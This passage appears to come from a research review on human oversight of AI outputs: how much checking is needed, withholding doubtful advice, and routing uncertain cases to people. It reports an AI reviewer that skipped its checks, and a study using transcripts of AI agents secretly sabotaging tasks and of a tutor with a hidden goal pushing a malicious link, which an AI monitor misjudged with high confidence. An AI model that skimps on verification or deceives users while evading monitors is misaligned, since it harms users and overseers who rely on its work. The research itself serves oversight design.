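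### Predictions about checking effort

Lijo's *Counting the Bandages*, whose model of checking appeared earlier, predicts how effort should change with the expected flaw rate. Each tenfold fall in the flaw rate should cut checking time by about 2.3κ minutes, where κ is the average time needed to find a flaw. If κ is 5 minutes, an AI that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy saves about 11.5 minutes per output, and so does one that improves from 99% to 99.9%, as long as the stakes are high enough to make checking worthwhile at all three accuracy levels.

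As explained earlier, a well-informed checker gains only time from these improvements, not fewer accepted flaws. Outputs that are easier to verify, for example because they cite their sources, should reduce both accepted flaws and total cost. If a checker underestimates the flaw rate by a factor of m, but still checks something, the total loss per output is

κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes

A checker who thinks flaws are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per output but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the additional missed flaws are counted. A checker who overestimates the flaw rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so guessing too high is safer when the rate is uncertain. When Lijo tried other search curves, the saving per tenfold improvement was no longer constant.

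The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. According to the prompt, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked more when the prompt gave a higher error rate, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of reviews. It looked up every figure in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% and above. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

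A warning did not undo the effect of a false error rate. When the prompt gave one-tenth of the true error rate, with an instruction to treat the figure as unverified, the reviewer called it unverified and then checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews.

Lijo points out that none of this is evidence about people. The result matters for operators who run AI reviewers in series, because a second reviewer that learns of the first one's good record may stop checking altogether.

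### When is it reasonable to check less?

The best defence of people who check less is that they are responding correctly to rarer flaws. Suppose a judge notices something suspicious in an output. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the judge would be to see it in a flawed output than in a sound one. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the judge should reject the output only if this ratio is above

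((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of an accepted flaw)

If missing a flaw is as bad as rejecting a sound output, a judge should reject an output when the evidence is more than 9 times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, assuming 10% of outputs are flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the threshold rises to 99 times. A judge who applies the higher threshold will miss a larger share of the flaws and also reject fewer sound outputs.

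Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, the mammography error rates from the laboratory would mean 1.2 missed cancers and 267 false alarms, while those from the clinic would mean 3 missed cancers and 198 false alarms. The clinic's stricter standard avoids about 39 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. If half the women had cancer, the same standard would miss 90 more cancers to avoid 35 false alarms, which would be indefensible. Evans and colleagues call the effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, but doubt that it is in medical screening, where a missed cancer is so serious.

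In the second study by Pennycook and colleagues, half of all headlines were false, but only 4 of the 20 unmarked ones were, so unmarked headlines deserved more trust. In their mathematical model, a person who reasons correctly should believe any unmarked headline more, including the false ones that were missed.

This defence fails if the judge overestimates the gatekeeper. Few judges know the flaw rate. In Lijo's main example, checking stops being worthwhile below a flaw rate of about 0.85%, and showing with 95% confidence that an AI has reached that level would require checking 352 outputs and finding no flaws. People may rely on a general impression instead. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI for clinical documents. These users said they checked 70% of outputs line by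 line on average, and those who trusted AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Yet 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. The survey can't show whether trust caused the lighter checking, or whether the users who checked less were right to do so.

The defence also assumes that the judge gives enough weight to the harm from accepting a flaw. A doctor who skims an AI-written note saves time, but the patient bears most of the risk. Incentives can only partly correct this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

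Some lapses are involuntary. As far as the measurements show, Cymek's participants caught less without saving any time, so all they could have gained was less mental effort. Asking people to slow down may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

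Even a judge who knows the overall flaw rate can cut back on the wrong checks, because a gatekeeper doesn't remove all kinds of flaw equally. In Fox and colleagues' test, the gatekeeper that checked only for support rejected notes with an omission hardly more often than clean ones. If 20% of notes had an omission before such screening, 19.9% of the approved notes would still have one. A doctor could reasonably spend less time looking for whatever errors this gatekeeper does remove, but would have no reason to look less carefully for missing facts.

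## What happens when the gatekeeper withholds doubtful AI advice?

Withholding doubtful AI advice should prevent errors like those the radiologists made when they followed wrong suggestions, as long as people then decide as well as they would have without any AI. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether they do.

### The assumption behind most simulations

Most evaluations of withholding are simulations. Researchers collect decisions from people working without AI, collect the AI's predictions for the same cases, and calculate what would have happened if a gatekeeper had hidden some of the predictions. If it hides a share w of them, the estimated accuracy is

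(1 − w) × accuracy with advice on the other cases + w × accuracy alone on the withheld cases

The figure for unaided accuracy comes from people who worked without any AI. But someone who is told that the AI's prediction is being withheld may take this as a sign that the case is hard, or that the AI found nothing. In a recent simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), hiding poor predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, and showing everything was better when the AI was more accurate. Such results, like the earlier calculation for student radiographers, hold only if people ignore the fact that a prediction was withheld.

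### Withholding predictions from clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient may have any combination of these conditions, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. The researchers judged these decisions against diagnoses that at least four physicians had made from the full medical records.

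An AI model scored each condition from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely), giving 135 scores for the 45 patients. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 scores to hide, from 23 patients. Most of these were wrong, but about 11% were correct, to imitate an imperfect gatekeeper. A real gatekeeper doesn't know the true diagnoses, so it would choose less well.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one of the 28 scores. Clinicians were randomly assigned either to see every score (125 clinicians) or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28 (134 clinicians). Before starting, the second group had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only decisions about the conditions with those 28 scores.

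| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unnecessary treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding prevented the extra unnecessary treatments that the wrong scores caused, but not the extra missed treatments. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 42 untreated when the AI deferred, compared with 31 without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this illness may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

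The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The researchers did not report testing whether 55% was better than 50%.

The results were more favourable for diagnosis, the preregistered primary outcome. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these conditions correctly without AI, 53% with the scores shown and 62% with them withheld. Compared with having no AI, withholding raised missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% and lowered false ones from 28% to 21%, though both changes could be due to chance. On these figures, clinicians could tell who had a condition as well as they could without AI, but were less inclined to diagnose it. But their treatment decisions became less discriminating. J, here the rate of needed treatment minus the rate of unnecessary treatment, fell from 0.29 without AI to 0.17 with withholding.

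These decisions are also only part of a clinician's work. Both groups saw the other 107 scores, which were right 91% of the time. For those conditions, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the withholding group. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with withholding. This rough calculation favors withholding because the gatekeeper had the correct answers, but it suggests that withholding can be the best of the three options even if people do worse on the withheld cases than they would without AI.

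### Why a deferral may look like a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. They had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this, but the survey wouldn't continue until they chose the right answer, so their confirmation is weak evidence that they understood. The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to think something is more likely because it comes to mind easily. The conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

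Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could also explain some of the differences between working alone and working with withheld scores.

The researchers also compared groups of clinicians, without testing for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

| Group | Correct treatment: no AI | Correct: scores shown | Correct: scores withheld | False negatives: no AI | False negatives: scores withheld |
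|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| Had used a clinical decision-support tool | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not used one | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

Wrong scores reduced accuracy more for the physician assistants and nurse practitioners than for the physicians, who have longer training, and withholding scores restored more accuracy in the less-trained group. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong advice harms less expert people more. However, missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, so longer training did not protect clinicians from misreading a deferral.

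Among clinicians who had used similar tools, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points when the AI deferred, and accuracy returned to its original level. Their experience may explain this, in which case training could reduce the problem. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Being a physician is unlikely to explain the difference, since physicians as a whole missed many more treatments when the AI deferred.

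The participants worked through simulated patient cases after a short introduction to an unfamiliar tool. Clinicians at work face more pressure to get decisions right, and they would have time to learn what a deferral means.

### Hiding the only answer or part of a set

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that telling people about a deferral helped them. It used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which wind and heat trigger so often that about 70% of the images contain no animal. An AI sorted the images and deferred to people on the roughly 1% where it was least reliable. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3.

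The experiment used 80 of the deferred images, half of which the AI had classified wrongly. 198 online participants decided whether each image contained an animal. The accompanying message mentioned the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither, and every participant saw all four versions. The table shows how often participants were right. Its two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

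| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concluded the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people looked. Since each participant saw all four versions, they may also have assumed that images without a message were easier and given them less attention. If so, mentioning the deferral would help people less when they see only one version.

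Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with no message, showing a wrong prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, while showing a correct one raised it by 5.1 points. People working without a message already agreed with the AI on 70% of the images it classified correctly, so there were fewer answers for a correct prediction to improve.

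Participants answered only one question per photograph, so hiding the prediction left them with no AI opinion on the image. The clinicians had three questions per patient, and when one score was hidden they could still see the other two. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may look less hard for pneumonia. The doctor may also assume that the AI has ruled out pneumonia if it is the only condition listed without a score.

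This could explain why deferral helped in one study and led to missed treatments in the other, but neither study compared hiding one answer with hiding the whole set. The studies also used different participants, tasks and methods of choosing what to hide. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with other levels of expertise.

A gatekeeper could avoid the problem by hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful, but this would also hide good advice. In the respiratory study, it would withhold 69 scores instead of 28, and most of the additional 41 were right. If clinicians then returned to their accuracy without AI, they would make about 2 more correct decisions on the 28 conditions (28 × 7 percentage points) but about 3 fewer on the other 41 (41 × 7 percentage points). This estimate treats the 41 as typical of all the accurate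 scores, so the difference between 2 and 3 means little, but hiding all three scores has no clear advantage.

Withholding part of a text may be riskier than withholding a score. If a gatekeeper deletes a doubtful sentence about an allergy from an AI-written clinical note and doesn't mark the gap, the note still looks complete. None of the experiments described here tested this.

### Willingness to follow the remaining advice

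Withholding can also change how people treat the advice they still receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned which answers were right.

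One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI advised only when its input would be highly valuable. On two of decisions three through six, chosen at random, this group saw only "No advice available." The AI's advice was always good, so withholding some of it could not improve its quality. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

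| Participants | Followed the advice after constant advice | Followed the advice after some withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall among the others could be due to chance. The effect of withholding varied with how expert people thought they were, but the accuracy of their first answers did not predict it.

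Withholding seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Before any withholding, the experts in both groups followed the advice about equally often when their first answer was wrong (57% with constant advice and 61% with selective advice). Afterwards, the rate was 41% with constant advice and 67% with selective advice. This comparison is based on only a small number of answers.

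Wolczynski and colleagues propose that mental burden explains the pattern. People who trust their own judgement have to decide whether to give way each time the AI disagrees, and after enough disagreements they may stop bothering. Withholding some advice gives them fewer recommendations to weigh. People who feel less sure of themselves use the advice to make hard decisions easier, so withholding it doesn't reduce their burden. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. The others reported 2.81 under both conditions.

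In the researchers' analysis, however, burden accounted for only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which self-rated experts' acceptance differed between the groups, or about 15%. Participants also reported their burden after making all the decisions, so those who had followed the advice may have remembered it as less tiring. The constant-advice group had another reason to lose patience. On the two decisions where the other group received no advice, the constant-advice group was always advised to choose a different good option, even if the first choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement followed less advice, but the constant-advice group included only 55 self-rated experts.

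A related proposal is to withhold even correct advice when it isn't worth the time it takes to consider. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an AI advisor that weighs how much its advice is likely to improve a decision against the effort an expert would spend reconciling contradictory advice with their own judgment. They evaluated it in simulations, so it is not yet clear whether real experts would save that effort.

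In the finance experiment, withholding good advice clearly reduced the share of good final answers. Over the third to sixth decisions, the share was 84% for less confident participants, compared with 93% when they always had advice, and 82% compared with 85% for self-rated experts. On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts did better after withholding (87% vs. 78%), while the others did worse (85% vs. 90%). A gatekeeper that withheld mainly bad advice would reduce good answers less, but withholding has less to offer when the decision-makers are unsure of themselves.

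Following advice more readily also helps only if the advice is good. Suppose that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice, and that withholding raises this rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. If the gatekeeper removes a share s of the wrong advice, the judge follows less wrong advice overall only if

(1 − s) × 53.3% < 38.2%

This requires s to be above about 28%. With a weaker gatekeeper, the judge would follow more wrong advice than if the gatekeeper had withheld nothing.

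The same risk appears in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022). In the study, 1,096 online participants estimated how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants who always saw the AI's estimate adopted it exactly in 31% of the cases where it differed from their own. Those who saw it for only a random selection of cases did so in 68%. Within that second group, people who happened to receive less advice also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that rare advice seems more valuable. Wolczynski and colleagues looked for such an effect and found that withholding did not make self-rated experts more confident in the AI's advice, so the reason remains uncertain.

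Withholding some of the AI's advice improved participants' estimates over constant advice only when a trained model chose which advice to show. Random withholding did not improve them, even though participants followed the advice more. On a scale where 1 is perfect, estimates scored 0.719 without advice, 0.755 with advice withheld at random, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.781 with the model's selection. Showing the AI's estimate in every case where it was better than the person's, and in no others, would have raised the score to 0.825.

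### Should the judge be told?

Telling people that an AI has selected their cases sometimes makes little difference to their accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had an AI give people the images it expected them to classify better than it could. Participants who knew that the AI had selected their images classified 84.5% correctly, and those who didn't know classified 83.7% correctly. Both groups did much better than people given a random set of images (67.1%), mainly because the AI had chosen images that suited them. Participants never saw any AI predictions, so they couldn't notice that one was missing.

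Secretly withholding advice is riskier when people normally see the AI's output, because they may assume the AI found nothing. For example, a system that marks suspected cancers on mammograms leaves an image unmarked when it finds none, so a radiologist cannot tell whether a gatekeeper has removed a doubtful mark. Readers in the British screening study described earlier found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked than they did when reading without AI. Secretly removing a mark could therefore make a doubtful case look clear. It would also mislead the people overseeing the system about its limits.

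Disclosure has drawbacks too. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians missed more treatments when they read that the AI had deferred than when they worked without AI. The study had no group whose scores were hidden without notice, so it is unclear whether the message caused this or the missing score alone would have. Explaining the policy may also raise trust in the advice that remains. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that any advice they received would be "high-confidence, high-value input". An operator who says this about a weak gatekeeper encourages people to accept the flawed advice it lets through.

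On balance, the case for telling the judge that an output was withheld is stronger wherever the judge could mistake its absence for a negative finding. The message should make clear that the AI has given no opinion on that question, and the operator should check that people act accordingly. Asking for a separate answer on each withheld item is probably not enough, since the clinicians already had to rate all three conditions for every patient.

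Another option is to ask for the judge's own answer before deciding whether to show the advice, as Noti and Chen did. If their system withheld its estimate, the participant's first answer stood, so withholding it could not influence that decision. But the judge must then work through every case unaided, which loses much of the time that AI advice might save. The pattern of errors can also still change. When the model selected when to show advice, participants rated 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low-risk, compared with 42% when advice was always shown. Their average score still improved because they wrongly rated fewer of the other defendants as high-risk (23% vs. 38%).

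## Which cases should go to people, and what should they be shown?

Routing by confidence saves much more human time than withholding doubtful advice, because people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. It can also raise accuracy, but only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

### Routing by confidence, step by step

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that the chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority verdict was the correct answer.

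The gatekeeper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs that failed a format check and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.75.

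Separately, 475 online participants checked the sentences without AI help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues then used the majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict everywhere else. This combination was right 89.3% of the time.

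| Sentences | AI | People (majority vote) | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or lower | 60.5% | 71.3% | People decide |
| The other 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | The AI decides |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

The figures for the 1,638 sentences can be calculated from the other figures. People's accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower on the low-confidence sentences, while the AI's was about 32 points lower. People therefore got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did, which accounts for the entire gain of 1.6 points. Using people's answers on the other sentences would have made the result worse.

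Routing does not correct the AI's confident errors. The AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided, and in a working system no person would have seen those errors. They make up about 60% of the errors in the combined result. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences routed to them, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

The 89.3% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

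### What to show people on the hard cases

An AI that can't reach a reliable verdict may still have found something useful, but people may adopt its mistakes along with its findings. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) pointed out that an AI assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

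Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to find out which parts of the AI's output help. One group worked without the AI, and the others each saw a different selection of its output. The table shows how often individuals in five of the groups were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
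|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Evidence without reasoning or a verdict was the only display that clearly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but lowered people's accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong about 40% of these sentences, the harm cancelled most of the benefit.

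The best display therefore depends on which cases people receive. On these figures, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict would work better than showing the evidence alone only on cases where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. There is little reason to send people such cases, because the AI can usually decide them better on its own.

Evidence may have been harmless partly because the AI could have quoted a sound source but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, a mistake that a careful reader could correct. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its quotations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations mislead.

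Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than people who worked alone for the same bonus. People also took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it.

The opposing reports neither misled nor helped people, unlike the longer debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The reports contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so participants may have ignored them. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides.

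### Practice changes the result

The groups were too small for majority votes, so the researchers gave the evidence display to another 264 participants. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% with unaided people.

But the two figures came from different waves of the study. Everyone who had taken part earlier could join the later wave, so some of the two-point gain may have come from practice rather than evidence.

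A third wave made this explanation more plausible. Unaided participants, many of whom now had practice, judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. The table compares three groups from the third wave. The fullest display included the AI's search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of the combined system |
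|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| The fullest display | 88.9% |

Showing evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display lowered individuals' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% without help. Routing still worked, since all three combinations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 87.7% of the time.

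These results fit the earlier evidence that skilled people gain less from AI advice. They also mean that an operator who tests a display once, on new staff, can't assume it will keep helping, because the same people may do better without it after a few months of practice.

### When routing adds almost nothing

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of work. The 1,886 items came from nine sources and included graduate-level science questions, long stories, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were 420 online participants without special expertise.

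The researchers dropped one source because the AI answered 98% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested routing on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% and people's majority vote on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%. Its gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items, which could easily be chance.

One reason for the small gain was that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Still, a router that always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have been right on about 78% of items. Actual routing captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain, so the shortage of items that only people got right explains just part of the failure. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were.

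A confidence score can be accurate on average but useless for choosing which items to send to people. If an AI is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every item, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches the AI's accuracy, but an operator can't use it to tell items apart. Routing requires a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

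On 191 items where GPT-5-mini was especially unsure, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.81. On the 306 deception transcripts, every score the researchers tried was close to 0.50, which is chance. The worst results came from transcripts of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging their task, about 40% of which GPT-5-mini misjudged while remaining highly confident. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

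A score that finds the AI's likely errors doesn't show where people would do better. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time. Those items were hard for people too, which is the main difference from the Google DeepMind study, where people beat the AI by almost 11 points on the cases it was unsure about. Before routing low-confidence cases to people, an operator needs to know how accurate people are on those cases in particular.

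The type of case might be a better guide than confidence to which cases should go to people. In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden goal, people noticed when the tutor steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI reviewing the transcripts was better at noticing suspicious links presented as educational resources. Among the factual searches, the 12 questions that only people got right each needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at questions that linked several facts. Xu and colleagues found these patterns after the fact, in small numbers of items, and did not test whether routing by type would work.

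The study tested two ways of helping people with low-confidence items. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because of items the AI had got right, where it rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

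The other method split each item into smaller questions and asked people mainly about those where the AI was unsure. It helped with searches that required several separate facts, but it failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Low-bandwidth oversight also risks leaving out the question that would reveal the problem.

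### More opportunity, but still no gain

A larger follow-up study suggests that the routing score is the bigger obstacle. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items related to AI oversight, choosing tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. People's majority vote was right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%.

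The researchers tried 260 combinations of task source, confidence score, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each, they used the routing rule that performed best on the test items, which gave routing an unfair advantage. Routing was still 0.3 points worse on average than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. Some combinations produced gains, but no method did so consistently.

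Help from the AI also made people less likely to correct its errors. When participants saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely fell, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a similar comparison, Gemini split up the task and answered most of the parts. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would have thought Gemini's help was working.

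These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the change. The display that worked best at Google DeepMind showed evidence without a verdict, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested it. Shi and colleagues recommend it as a starting point, although the only support for it so far comes from the less practised participants on a single task.

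One of their results does support keeping people involved. People's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60. Because models tend to share errors, a person's answer can be a more useful second opinion than another model's, provided the person hasn't already seen the first model's answer.

### Deciding without seeing the AI

Independent aggregation uses disagreement instead of confidence to decide when a case needs more attention. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hybrid confirmation tree and compares it with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice.

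Let p be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If there are two possible answers and all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree.

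If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the formula gives 82.6%, better than either alone. Rearranging it shows that the method beats the AI alone only if

a < p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

For people's votes to improve the result, the AI's accuracy must be below about 84% when p is 70%, and below about 69% when p is 60%. If the AI is much better than the available people, their votes make the result worse.

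When people see the AI's advice instead, the result depends on how they respond to disagreement. Let H be the share of right advice that they adopt when it contradicts their own answer, and F the share of wrong advice. Accuracy is then

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

Showing advice works well if people can tell good advice from bad, so that H is high and F is low. Independent aggregation doesn't require this skill, but people need to be able to solve the problem themselves.

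Berger and colleagues compared the two methods using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. For every case, they formed all possible pairs of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what each pair would have decided. Independent aggregation was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points, although the two methods were practically equal in the dataset with the smallest gain.

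In four of the datasets, some participants had also seen explanations of the AI's judgment. Independent aggregation did better in 11 of these 16 comparisons, about the same in 2 and worse in 3. The three worse results all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on their own, so asking a second person was little better than guessing.

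The advantage came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| The disagreement | Share of all cases | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

A second person recovered many right answers that people had rejected as advice, which added about 7.8 points overall (21% × 37 points). The second person also accepted more of the AI's errors, which subtracted about 4.3 points (13% × 33 points). The net gain of 3.5 points is close to the pooled estimate.

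People in these datasets were more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, which seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias. One likely reason is that, in several of the datasets, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, saw the AI's suggestion as they formed their opinion.

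Independent aggregation is a questionable choice when the main purpose of human review is to catch the AI's errors. Independent aggregation was 10.4 points more accurate than showing advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. This advantage disappears if a mistake does about three times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right.

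It also takes more human work. The first person judges every case, and a second person was needed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation could reserve its best people for the second role. For the least accurate third of participants, independent aggregation with a highly accurate second person was 17 points better than receiving AI advice. With an equally inaccurate second person, it was about 1 point worse.

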